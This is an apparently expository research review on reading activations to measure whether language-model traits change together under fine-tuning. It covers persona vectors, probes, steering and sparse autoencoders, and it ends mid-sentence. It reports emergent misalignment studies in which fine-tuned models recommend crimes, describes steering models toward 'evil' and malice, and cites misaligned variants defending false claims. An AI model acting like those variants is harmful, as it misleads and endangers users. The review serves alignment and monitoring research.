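# Reading activations to measure whether language-model traits change together under fine-tuning

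## What it means for traits to change together, and why to look inside the model

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a smaller set of examples, usually to adapt it to a task or change some aspect of its behaviour. It often also affects behaviour well outside the subject of the examples. For instance, a developer who trains a model to be more agreeable may find that it has also become less honest. These changes may be linked inside the model, or they may just happen to occur together. One way to try to tell the difference is to measure the model's dispositions from its internal activations, the numbers it computes while it runs, instead of from the text it writes.

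The best-known case of such spreading is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow bad data leads to broadly harmful behaviour. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025, after they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with deliberate security holes and it gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to programming. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect from bad advice in fields such as health, law and personal finance. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o only on wrong answers about car maintenance. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, it began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money, whereas the original GPT-4o suggested freelance work. Copies fine-tuned on correct advice in the same fields stayed aligned, so the subject matter alone does not explain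 the change.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of thirteen datasets and scored the 104 resulting models for eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and hallucination. They used roughly 400 test items per behaviour and left out items from the same subject area as the training data. The behaviours largely rose together. A single component with a positive weight on all eight accounted for 77.5% of the variance in the changes. Deception and help with weapons of mass destruction followed this component least closely. Fine-tuned models with the same overall rate of misalignment often differed a good deal in which behaviours had changed.

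The phenomenon is also less robust than the early demonstrations suggested. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced it but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. The rapid recovery that earlier work had reported after a little benign training largely disappeared once they controlled for response length.

### Co-movement and entanglement

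A trait is a disposition that shows across many prompts, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), honesty or malice. A variant is one fine-tuned version of a base model. The GPT-4o copies trained on wrong and correct car advice are two variants. A researcher can score many variants for two traits and correlate the changes from the base model, treating each variant as one data point, just as a study of height and weight treats each person.

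Co-movement means that changes in two traits are correlated across variants, whatever the cause. Entanglement is the narrower, causal claim that changing one trait in the model changes the other. A table of trait scores is enough to compute co-movement, but it cannot establish entanglement, because a correlation between two trait scores has at least three possible sources.

One reason traits may change together is that they are linked inside the model. Wang and colleagues explain emergent misalignment this way. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many learned features, only a few of them active at once, and found a feature that responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned variants. They propose that GPT-4o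 learned to imitate many characters during its original training, and that amplifying a malicious one is an easy way to fit wrong car advice but also brings out the character's other habits. The link is selective, since strengthening the feature produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors.

Training data that teach both traits at once produce the same correlation even when the traits are not linked in the model. If every dishonest example in a dataset is also boastful, a model in which honesty and modesty were independent would still learn dishonesty and boastfulness together. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reports a pattern that fits this. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on answers about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sport, in five grades of wrongness. Dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism drifted most in the fine-tuned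 variants, and drifted further as the answers got worse. When the researchers passed the training data through the base model, before any fine-tuning, the same three traits also rose with wrongness. This suggests that the data taught the traits together but doesn't settle it, because the researchers measured the data and the variants with the same instruments, and any error those instruments share would appear in both sets of measurements.

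The third source is the measurement. Suppose that the scores $x$ and $y$ for two traits consist of the true levels $A$ and $B$ plus an error $e$ that both scores share, and that the error is unrelated to the traits. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)=\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)+\mathrm{Var}(e).$$

The scores covary even if the traits are unrelated and the first term is therefore zero. Method variance is variation that comes from how a researcher measures a trait, not from the trait itself.

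Scores can also rise or fall together because some variants absorb more fine-tuning than others. This could explain the 77.5% component. Domingues and colleagues subtracted each dataset's average before computing it, which leaves mainly differences between the eight base models, and these were large. On a scale where 1 is the worst attainable result, the average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, whose unusual architecture may have left the fine-tuning method little to act on. Pooling models that differ this much would produce a strong common component even if no two behaviours were linked within any of them. This is a good reason to compare variants of a single base model.

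*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) describes "spillover", the effect that training a model towards one trait has on its other traits. In the model Qwen3.5-9B, a large fraction of the spillover did not depend on which trait the training targeted. The spillover between two traits also differed by direction. Under supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers, the effect of training trait A on trait B correlated only weakly with the effect of training B on A (0.18). Under a reinforcement-learning method, the correlation was much stronger (0.56). Training one trait may therefore affect another more than the reverse, and these effects may depend on the training method.

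### How a questionnaire can create a correlation

Suppose a questionnaire takes answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with ten items on sycophancy ("I tell people what they want to hear") and ten on malice ("I enjoy seeing others fail"). A variant that strongly agrees with every item scores 5 on both traits, and one that strongly disagrees with every item scores 1 on both. In a sample that includes a few of each, the sycophancy and malice scores will correlate strongly, although the answers carry no information about either trait.

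Milder tendencies have the same effect. In the table below, the true levels of the two traits are uncorrelated across four invented variants. Each variant also has a response bias, a tendency to answer higher or lower on the scale regardless of the item.

| Variant | True sycophancy | True malice | Response bias | Sycophancy score | Malice score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 2.5 | +1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
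| B | 2.5 | 3.5 | −1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| C | 3.5 | 2.5 | −1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| D | 3.5 | 3.5 | +1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The true levels are uncorrelated, but the scores have a correlation of 0.8. The usual remedy is to reverse half the items, so that agreeing with "I correct people when they are wrong" counts against sycophancy. The bias then raises the score on half the items and lowers it by the same amount on the other half, so the averages return to the true levels.

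Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, write the same idea as a formula. The answer of respondent $i$ to item $j$ is

$$x_{ij}=m+k_j(\theta_i-m)+b_i+\varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ the trait, $b_i$ the response bias and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ noise. The sign $k_j$ is +1 for an ordinary item and −1 for a reversed one. It multiplies the trait and leaves the bias alone, which is why reversed items can separate the two. If traits drive the answers, respondents who agree more with the ordinary items should agree less with the reversed ones. Among some 21,000 people who took a 300-item personality inventory, that is what happened, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 depending on the trait. Among 56 language models the correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81.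 Meyer and colleagues attribute 81–90% of the variation between models to response bias, against 9–16% between people. Five of the models gave the same number in answer to every single item.

The bias can take forms other than agreement. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) found a lean towards agreeing in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, although it was not statistically significant for GPT-4. But Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that five models leaned towards the word "no" in English, four of them even when "no" signalled agreement. In Meyer and colleagues' sample the bias ran in both directions. Bias in either direction can create a false correlation if the variants differ in how biased they are. The 56 models were mostly unrelated systems, so they don't establish how much variants of one base model differ in this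 respect. Subtracting the base model's score removes the bias only if fine-tuning leaves it unchanged.

Researchers can avoid rating scales by having a second language model grade free-form answers, but if the grader marks down clumsy prose on every trait, the scores again share an error. A test can also fail to detect a change. Domingues and colleagues also gave their fine-tuned models the eight open-ended questions commonly used in studies of emergent misalignment. Models fine-tuned on insecure code averaged a misalignment rate of 0.00 on those questions, although the longer test showed a clear increase in discrimination.

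### Activations, directions and scores

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers the model computes at a given layer and token. Researchers usually take it from the residual stream, the running sum that layers read from and add to. In mid-sized models the vector may have around 4,000 entries, so one can think of it as a point in a space of that many dimensions.

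A trait direction is a unit vector (a vector of length one) in this space that should track one trait. The usual way to find one is to contrast activations under prompts that elicit the trait with activations under prompts that suppress it. The trait score is the dot product of the activation $h$ with the direction $d$, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. It measures how far the activation extends along the direction. The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so for two unit vectors it is just the dot product. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

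A two-dimensional example shows how this works. Let the direction for malice be (1, 0) and the direction for sycophancy be (0.6, 0.8). Their cosine is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. Suppose the base model's average activation on some set of prompts is (1, 2). Its malice score is 1 and its sycophancy score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. Fine-tuning then moves the average to (3, 2), so the activation shift is (2, 0), which lies along the malice direction. Malice rises by 2, and sycophancy rises by 1.2 even though the average did not move along the second axis, which only the sycophancy direction uses. If the shift had been (2, −1.5), malice would still have risen by 2, but sycophancy would not have changed. Direction overlap, a non-zero cosine between two trait directions, can therefore be enough to make two trait scores change together. If the shifts across many variants were spread evenly over all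 directions, the changes in the two scores would have a correlation of 0.6, equal to the cosine.

### What activations offer, and what they may bring along

Activation scores are attractive because there is no answer format to parse. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho et al., 2026) tracks seven traits by running 115 neutral prompts through each variant and reading the activation at the last token of the input, before the model has written anything. There is no rating scale for a habit of saying "yes" to distort, and no grader is involved in the score. Activation scores are also a response to the fragility of questionnaires. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Ma, Zhang and Weng, 2026) notes that small changes of wording can shift a questionnaire score substantially even when the model has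 not changed, and it reports much more stable results from activations. Its method still relies on a judge, however, because it locates the model's neutral state between a trait-promoting and a trait-avoiding prompt, then converts that position into a score using the judge's grades for the answers at the two ends.

The more general worry is that the directions depend on the prompts used to define them, and prompts for different traits can share content. One of Nghiem and colleagues' prompts for suppressing power-seeking begins, "You are fully corrigible and deferential to human oversight." Corrigibility, the readiness to accept correction, is another of their seven traits, so the prompts create some opposition between the two directions before any variant exists. In all four of their main models, the directions for desirable traits had positive cosines with one another on average and negative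 ones with the directions for power-seeking, sycophancy and confidence.

Shared wording is probably not the only cause of overlap. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) built directions for 240 traits from contrasting prompts and looked for the main axis along which they differ. At one end were traits expected of a chatbot, such as conscientious, methodical and calm, and at the other were flippant, mercurial and bitter. The researchers also built a related direction from characters instead of traits. Adding it to the activations or subtracting it from them affected behaviour, and pushing a model away from the assistant end made it more likely to take on other identities. So the common element seems to be something real in the model. It could still contaminate trait scores, because prompting a model to be malicious or flippant also means prompting it to stop acting like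 an assistant, and each direction may record that departure as well as its own trait.

The amount of overlap also depends on how the directions are derived. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) compared two methods for the five standard personality traits. Regression, which fits directions to known trait scores, gave directions with little overlap between traits. The second method, which takes the direction along which activations vary most, gave directions that tended to line up across traits, apparently because they held no information about the traits. Two researchers using different methods could therefore disagree about how closely the same model's traits are related. Some of that disagreement should become visible if they also measure the traits by other means, as psychologists do in a multitrait-multimethod design, which measures each of several traits in several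 ways.

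## Building a direction for one trait

In 2025 Chen and colleagues built directions for character traits, which they called persona vectors, by comparing a model's activations under prompts that elicit a trait with those under prompts that suppress it. They extended a technique that Rimsky and colleagues had formalised a year earlier for steering models. Later studies differ in which tokens and layers they read and in how they turn the activations into a direction, and each of these choices can change what the direction measures.

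### From prompts to a direction

The seven-trait study by Nghiem and colleagues uses a simple form of the procedure. For each trait, they prepared five system prompts that elicit it and five that suppress it. (A system prompt is an instruction the model reads before the conversation starts.) One of the eliciting prompts for harmlessness describes a safe assistant that refuses requests that could cause harm. Its counterpart describes an assistant willing to help with anything without considering safety or ethics. They drafted the prompts with a language model, Claude Haiku, then selected and edited them by hand.

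The researchers combined every system prompt with the same 30 user questions, including "Is it ever okay to lie?" and "What happens after we die?". With five eliciting prompts and five suppressing prompts, this gave 150 activations for each pole and 300 for each direction. Because both poles use the same questions, most of the questions' effect on the activations cancels when the researchers subtract one pole's average from the other's.

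If $\bar{\mathbf h}^{+}$ is the mean of the 150 activations under eliciting prompts and $\bar{\mathbf h}^{-}$ the mean of the 150 under suppressing prompts, the trait direction is

$$\mathbf d=\frac{\bar{\mathbf h}^{+}-\bar{\mathbf h}^{-}}{\lVert\bar{\mathbf h}^{+}-\bar{\mathbf h}^{-}\rVert}.$$

The denominator is the length of the difference, so $\mathbf d$ has length one. Suppose that in two dimensions the mean under sycophantic prompts is (4, 5) and the mean under the opposite prompts is (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8), the sycophancy direction of the earlier example. The original length is worth recording because it provides a scale for changes in the score. A variant whose sycophancy score rises by 1 has moved a fifth of the distance between the two means.

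Some models need small changes to the procedure. Gemma 2 does not support system prompts, so Nghiem and colleagues put the instruction in the first user message and added a fixed reply in which the assistant agrees to follow it. They used the same format whenever they took activations from Gemma 2.

### Prompt tokens or response tokens

Nghiem and colleagues read the activations at the last token of the input, which takes little compute because the model doesn't have to write anything. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), Zeng, Emami and Choi followed Chen and colleagues' method more closely. To build directions for 53 traits in two models, they let the model answer under each prompt and averaged the activations over the tokens of the answer.

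At the end of the prompt, a model has read an instruction to be malicious but has not yet acted on it. A direction built from activations at that point may therefore partly capture the instruction, or even the model's preparation to refuse it. One of Zeng and colleagues' models, gpt-oss-20b, refused to answer whenever the word "evil" appeared in the system prompt. The failure was visible because they had no evil answers to average. If they had read the last prompt token instead, they would have had a full set of activations and could have computed a direction without noticing that the model was about to refuse.

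Response tokens are closer to the behaviour itself, but their activations will reflect any difference between the answers at the two poles, including length, vocabulary and subject. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) built directions for four affective states (wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity) by averaging over responses of up to 64 tokens. They acknowledge that the directions may capture something closer to expressed affect than to a state independent of the conversation.

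Averaging over responses also works only if the responses show the trait. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) started with 100 responses per trait, using 20 questions and five phrasings of the instruction. A second model scored each response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and they dropped responses that scored too low on either. Filtering removes refusals and gibberish, but it also makes the method depend on a judge model again, because that model's scores determine which responses define, for example, the sycophancy direction.

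Scores from a single token can change a lot with the prompt. Martorell and Bianchi read the token at which the assistant's message begins, as do Nghiem and colleagues. When the user asked about the length of the previous response instead of sending an ordinary message, the affective scores shifted by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, even though the question has nothing to do with affect. Anyone who reads a single token should therefore give the base model and all its variants exactly the same prompts, and should not compare scores from different kinds of prompt.

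### Which layer

Every layer has its own activations, so each gives its own direction. One way to choose a layer is to test how well its direction separates new examples of the two poles. Martorell and Bianchi wrote 20 short texts per pole, such as "I feel light and excited about today" for happiness, and scored them at each candidate layer. They kept the layer with the largest Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two groups' mean scores divided by the standard deviation within the groups. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, they chose layer 9 for wellbeing and layer 18 for interest. Across models and states, $d$ at the chosen layers ranged from 1.54 to 6.29. Martorell and Bianchi note that these values are somewhat inflated because they come from the same texts used to choose the layer.

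Nghiem and colleagues chose the layer by steering instead. They added each layer's directions to the model's activations as it answered 20 new prompts, and looked for the layer where this changed the answers most while leaving them coherent. They chose layer 14 for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, layer 16 for Qwen 2.5 7B and layer 21 for Gemma 2 9B. For Qwen, steering at layer 14 had a slightly stronger effect (0.589 against 0.561 on their scale), but they preferred layer 16 because more of the answers were coherent.

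Nghiem and colleagues used a single layer per model for all seven traits. Studying how traits change together more or less requires a shared layer, because a cosine between directions from two different layers has no clear meaning. Sharing a layer seems to make the individual directions only slightly worse. Nghiem and colleagues found that the shared layer was close to the best one for every trait, and Zeng and colleagues found that the best layers for different traits clustered tightly.

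The two criteria can favour different parts of the model. *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (2025) compared personas defined by ethical and political views, among other things, and found large differences in activations only in the final third of the layers. Nghiem and colleagues, however, chose layers near the middle. A possible explanation is that personas who speak differently are easy to tell apart in the last layers, where the model is close to choosing its words, but a direction added there has few layers left in which to affect the answer. If so, the layer with the best separation may give a direction that reflects wording more than the trait.

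### Mean difference, scaled difference or trained probe

A mean difference doesn't account for how much each coordinate of the activation varies. This matters in models such as Gemma 3, where one coordinate holds a large share of the activation variance. Suppose this coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 within each pole and happens to differ by 5 on average between them, while a second coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 and differs by 1. The mean difference (5, 1) lies almost entirely along the first coordinate, where the poles are only 0.05 standard deviations apart. The second coordinate separates the poles much better but hardly affects the score.

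Martorell and Bianchi deal with this by dividing the difference in each coordinate by the variance of that coordinate within the poles. For coordinate $i$,

$$v_i\propto\frac{\bar h_i^{+}-\bar h_i^{-}}{\tfrac12\left(\mathrm{Var}_i^{+}+\mathrm{Var}_i^{-}\right)}.$$

In the example, this gives 5/10,000 for the first coordinate and 1 for the second, so the useful coordinate now dominates. Without the scaling, the separation between the poles in the Gemma models collapsed or changed sign over whole ranges of layers.

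A trained probe goes further and also takes account of correlations between coordinates. A common kind is logistic regression, which learns weights that best predict which pole an activation came from. When the activations at both poles are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best weights are

$$\mathbf w\propto\Sigma^{-1}\left(\bar{\mathbf h}^{+}-\bar{\mathbf h}^{-}\right).$$

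If the coordinates are uncorrelated, $\Sigma$ is diagonal and the formula reduces to Martorell and Bianchi's scaling. With correlated coordinates, the probe can have a nonzero weight on a coordinate where the poles don't differ.

In a two-dimensional example, the poles of malice differ by (1, 0), so the mean-difference direction is (1, 0). Both coordinates have a variance of 1 within each pole, with a correlation of 0.8, because formal answers raise both. The formula gives the probe weights proportional to (1, −0.8), or (0.78, −0.62) after normalising, so its cosine with the mean-difference direction is only 0.78. The second coordinate has the same mean at both poles but varies with formality, so its negative weight subtracts the part of the first coordinate that comes from formality. This raises the separation between the poles from 1 standard deviation to 1.67.

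The two directions can disagree about what fine-tuning did to a variant:

| What fine-tuning changed | Activation shift | Change in mean-difference score | Change in probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malice only | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Formality only | (0.8, 1) | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| The second coordinate, for some other reason | (0, 1) | 0.00 | −0.62 |

For the variant that became more formal, the probe correctly shows no rise in malice, while the mean difference shows one. In the last row, the mean difference is correct, and the probe shows a fall in malice that did not happen because it counts any rise in the second coordinate as formality. A probe therefore works well as long as the coordinates are correlated in the variants as they were in the original data. Fine-tuning can change those correlations, which is a reason to prefer the mean difference, even though it is cruder, or at least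 to compute both.

300 activations of about 4,000 coordinates each are too few to estimate $\Sigma$ well enough to invert it. The usual remedy is to add a constant $\lambda$ to its diagonal. A very large $\lambda$ makes the correlations negligible and brings the probe back to the mean difference, so the choice of $\lambda$ determines how far apart the two are.

### Testing a direction

A probe's high accuracy on its training data is not evidence that it has found a trait. In a space with more dimensions than data points, a flat boundary can generally separate any two groups of points. A linear probe could perfectly separate the 300 activations even if a researcher had assigned each one to a group by coin toss.

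Accuracy on new data is more informative, but how informative depends on what is new. If the test uses new questions with the old system prompts, the probe can succeed by detecting the prompts' wording. Martorell and Bianchi avoid this with short texts that contain no instruction. In a second test, they told the model in the middle of a conversation to answer in, for example, the happiest way possible, then deleted the instruction and scored the answer on its own. Answers written under the instruction for the high end of a scale scored higher than those for the low end in all 32 combinations of model and affective state, and the difference was significant in 31.

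A probe with perfect accuracy on new data may still rely on something that usually accompanies the trait. If malicious answers in the data contain more swearing, for example, the probe may detect swearing, and a variant that only swears more would then look more malicious. The probe may also find information that is present in the activations but that the model does not use to produce its answers.

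Steering addresses the second question. The researcher adds the direction to the activations while the model writes, and checks whether the trait becomes more visible in the text. Moskvoretskii and colleagues write this as

$$\mathbf h\leftarrow\mathbf h+c\,\mu\,\mathbf d,$$

where $\mu$ is the average length of the activations at that layer. The coefficient $c$ is then a fraction of the typical activation, so that the same value means roughly the same push in different models. A push that is too strong produces nonsense. Nghiem and colleagues tried four strengths and kept the largest at which at least 90% of the answers stayed coherent at every candidate layer.

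Martorell and Bianchi generated pairs of answers, one steered towards each pole of a trait, and had a judge model pick the answer that showed more of the trait. The judge was correct in 63–97% of cases, depending on the model and the trait, with a median of 82%. In two models, however, stronger steering did not make impulsivity easier to recognise.

The results of Nghiem and colleagues were weaker. Their judge compared steered answers with unsteered ones. Each comparison scored 1 if the trait moved the right way, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise, so steering with no effect would score about 0.5. Averaged over the seven traits at the chosen layer, Llama scored 0.689 and Gemma 0.634, but Mistral scored only 0.521, with a confidence interval from 0.473 to 0.568. There is therefore little evidence that Mistral's directions as a group influence behaviour, even though they were useful for detecting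 misaligned variants.

A direction can be valid even if adding it doesn't strengthen the trait, because some traits are already near their maximum. In Zeng and colleagues' study, a judge gave both unsteered models at least 70 out of 100 on all nine traits that concern work as an agent, such as being collaborative or goal-oriented, and steering could add at most a few points. For traits like these, and probably for honesty and helpfulness in most chatbots, it is more informative to subtract the direction and see whether the trait weakens.

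### How much depends on the prompts

Another researcher would write different prompts for the same trait, which could change the direction. Nghiem and colleagues tested how much it would change by rebuilding each direction from a random three of the five prompts at each pole. They did this 20 times for each of seven traits in four models, for 560 directions in total. Their average cosine with the original directions was 0.94, and 84% of the cosines were above 0.9. The lowest was 0.68, for power-seeking in Llama.

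The 0.94 overstates the agreement between the new and old directions, because the new ones reuse prompts from the old ones. Even if the five prompts at each pole produced orthogonal vectors of equal length, the average of three would have a cosine of $\sqrt{3/5}\approx0.77$ with the average of five. The relevant range is therefore 0.77 to 1. The worst case for power-seeking falls below this range, which suggests that one or two prompts dominated that direction.

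A simple model gives an idea of what would happen with entirely new prompts. Suppose that each prompt contributes the same signal, with squared length $s^2$, plus unrelated noise with squared length $\sigma^2$. The expected cosine between the three-prompt and five-prompt directions is then approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2+\sigma^2/5}{s^2+\sigma^2/3}}.$$

Setting this to 0.94 gives $s^2\approx0.81\,\sigma^2$. Two directions built from separate sets of five prompts share only the signal, so their cosine would be $s^2/(s^2+\sigma^2/5)\approx0.80$. This estimate is rough because it relies on an average over traits that differ in stability. A direct test would compare directions from two sets of prompts written by different people.

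The closest thing to such a test is a second experiment, in which Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4.1 paraphrase all 70 prompts while keeping their meaning and intensity. The resulting directions had a mean cosine of 0.88 with the originals, and the lowest was 0.65, for power-seeking in Qwen. It makes sense that the mean is higher than the 0.80 estimated for new prompts, because paraphrases keep the content of each prompt.

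A cosine of 0.65 corresponds to an angle of about 49 degrees. If shifts were spread evenly across all directions, the power-seeking scores from the two sets of prompts would correlate at only 0.65, even though both sets are meant to measure the same trait in the same model. Real shifts are concentrated in a few directions, so the correlation could be higher or lower. The directions were built to detect misaligned variants, and the paraphrased ones ranked the variants almost as well as the originals but needed a new alarm threshold. For a study of correlations between traits, it would be sensible to report the stability of each direction separately, since the average can be 0.94 even when one trait's direction depends heavily on the wording of the prompts.

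### Keeping style out of the direction

Malicious answers usually differ from kind ones in tone as well as intent, so a direction built from them will contain both differences. Sometimes the prompts explicitly request a style. For sadness, Martorell and Bianchi request subdued, heavy wording with no exclamation marks, and want the sadness to show mostly in phrasing and cadence. Including style may be acceptable when measuring mood, but it would be a serious flaw when measuring malice, because fine-tuning on terse or informal text could then appear to change the model's values.

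*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compares activations on identical text. The model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, first answers a question under a neutral system prompt. It then reads this answer twice, once under a system prompt that describes the writer as someone who gives dangerously reckless and harmful guidance, and once under a prompt that describes the writer as someone who gives careful and helpful guidance. Nadaf checks that the answer's tokens are identical in both passes, averages the activations over them in each pass, and subtracts one average from the other. The difference comes from what the model has read about the writer, since the answer's content and phrasing are the same in both passes.

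The two system prompts still differ in wording and length, and traces of these differences may persist in the activations over the answer. The design also shows only that the model represents the writer differently, not that it would act differently. Nadaf tested for a change in behavior by adding the extracted directions to the unmodified model. The model then gave misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time, while adding a random vector of the same length had no such effect.

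Identical text doesn't entirely rule out style either, since a model that expects a reckless writer may also expect a certain way of writing. Nadaf therefore extracted style in the same way, from pairs of prompts such as formal against casual and terse against florid, and compared it with the trait. Each of four domains (medicine, finance, sport and code) had 12 pairs of prompts. Reading 24 layers for each pair gave 288 difference vectors per domain, and Nadaf kept the four main directions among them. These directions span a four-dimensional subspace of the activation space.

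To compare two subspaces of dimension $k$, Nadaf uses the overlap

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos^2\theta_i,$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the principal angles, which generalise the angle between two lines. It is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are at right angles, and for single directions it is just the squared cosine. The persona subspaces of different domains had an average overlap of 0.513, compared with 0.00078 for random subspaces. This means that being told of a reckless writer changes the activations in a similar way whether the subject is medicine or code.

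Style overlapped even more across domains, at 0.801, because a contrast between formal and casual looks much the same in any subject. This doesn't show that persona is a kind of style, which is better tested by comparing the two directly. Nadaf combined the four domains into one eight-dimensional subspace for persona and another for style, and their overlap was 0.182. Measured this way, about 82% of the persona subspace lies outside the style subspace.

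An overlap of 0.182 is still over a hundred times the overlap expected by chance (0.00156), and Nadaf reports that only one or two of the eight principal angles contribute appreciably to it. The eight squared cosines must add up to 8 × 0.182 ≈ 1.46, so at least one of them must be large. The persona subspace therefore seems to contain a direction that is mostly style, alongside several that have almost nothing to do with style. A single trait direction built from the same material could be like either kind or anything in between, so the 82% figure may not hold for a particular trait. The figures also come from one model and one set of style prompts, and Nadaf notes that different prompts could change what counts as style.

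It helps to build a few style directions with the same procedure and check each trait direction against them. In a related test, Nghiem and colleagues built directions for seven concepts such as verbosity, formality and humour. When used to detect misaligned variants, these directions missed 36.9% of the dangerous ones, while the trait directions missed 1.8%. The trait directions evidently contain much information that general features of style do not.

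### Does a direction survive a change of persona?

Researchers usually extract a direction while the model plays its default role of a helpful assistant. *Personascope measuring how deeply LLMs adopt personas*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defines a persona as the character a model is currently speaking as, including its goals, beliefs, values and traits. Fine-tuning or a prompt can change this character.

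*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, tested whether trait directions change when a model takes on different personas. The researchers extracted directions for the same traits again while prompts had the model play each persona. The direction for a trait such as assertiveness depended materially on the active persona. The differences were consistent across traits and personas, and they went along with differences in how well steering and probes worked. The paper concludes that probes and steering vectors may degrade as a model moves away from the standard assistant.

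This complicates the study of fine-tuned variants, because the variants of most interest are often those that have moved furthest from the assistant. Lu and colleagues found that distance from the assistant is the main axis along which personas differ, so a change along it is not unusual. A direction from the base model may be accurate for variants that still act like the assistant but less accurate for those that have turned malicious. The error would then depend on how misaligned a variant is, and this alone could make several trait scores change together.

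Fine-tuning may also change how a model represents the trait a direction is meant to track. *When role playing do models believe what they say*, another LessWrong post, reports that fine-tuning that causes emergent misalignment shifts the model's representation of truth broadly. In all three model families, the fine-tuned models also defended false claims far more often than aligned models did. If a variant's honesty score falls, the variant may have become less honest, or it may now represent honesty along a different direction.

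However, at least one trait direction kept its effect when moved from a fine-tuned variant to its base model. Zeng and colleagues could not extract a direction for "evil" from gpt-oss-20b, so they extracted one from a fine-tuned variant that would produce the necessary examples. Adding this direction to the original model brought out evil behaviour, although some refusals remained in the model's written reasoning.

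### Persona vectors through pretraining

A much harsher test is to follow a direction throughout a model's training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues did this for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor in OLMo-3-7B. They used 17 of the copies that the model's developers published from different stages of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text.

A model still in pretraining does not follow instructions, so they replaced the system prompt with a description of a character called Alex and asked what Alex would do in a given situation. Usable directions appeared after just 0.22% of pretraining. They may exist even earlier, but the method can't find them until the model can write coherent sentences. The traits developed at different rates. The effect of steering towards evil levelled off after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end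 of pretraining.

The earliest directions had a cosine of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. That is a weak resemblance but well above chance, since two random directions in a space of some 4,000 dimensions would rarely have a cosine above 0.05. Later directions generally steered the finished chatbot more strongly, but the early ones could still steer it. The main exception was in a second model, Apertus-8B, where directions for evil from before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on the finished version.

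A direction at such a wide angle to the final one can still work for steering, even if it is a poor measure of the trait. Pushing a model along a direction with a cosine of 0.3 to the final direction also pushes it along the final direction, by 0.3 times as much, and the rest of the push may do little. Successful steering can therefore show that a direction has something to do with a trait, but many quite different directions would also succeed. Measurement requires a closer match, because every movement along the remaining part of the direction affects the score. If shifts were spread evenly across all directions, scores from the earliest and final directions would correlate at only about 0.3.

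The behaviour that made up each trait also changed during training. Sadism became more common early in pretraining among the answers that defined the evil direction. Talking around a problem became rarer among the sycophantic answers, though this change did not recur in Apertus. Some of the change in a direction may therefore come from the model behaving differently when asked to be evil, and not just from it representing the same behaviour in a new way.

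The format of the prompts made less difference. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also extracted evil directions from dialogues and from stories, and tested each direction on all three formats. Almost every combination raised the evil score significantly. The test format mattered more than the source format. Every direction had its largest effect on dialogues, adding 19 to 26 points out of 100.

Fine-tuning usually changes a model far less than pretraining does, so a base model's directions should carry over to its variants better than these figures suggest. The researcher can check this by extracting the direction again in a few variants, including the most misaligned ones, and computing its cosine with the original. If the cosine is about as high as it is between directions from two sets of prompts in the base model, there is no reason to replace the original direction. If it is much lower,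 it would be safer to set those variants aside or report how the results change without them. Using a new direction for each variant would not solve the problem, because the scores would no longer lie on a common axis.

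## Using sparse-autoencoder features to measure traits

To build a persona vector, a researcher first names a trait and describes it in prompts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a large set of directions, called features, from a model's activations without labels, and the researcher then works out what each feature responds to. This can reveal changes that nobody thought to look for, but a feature may not correspond to any trait.

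### How an SAE represents an activation

An SAE is a small neural network that encodes an activation and then rebuilds it. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write the two steps as

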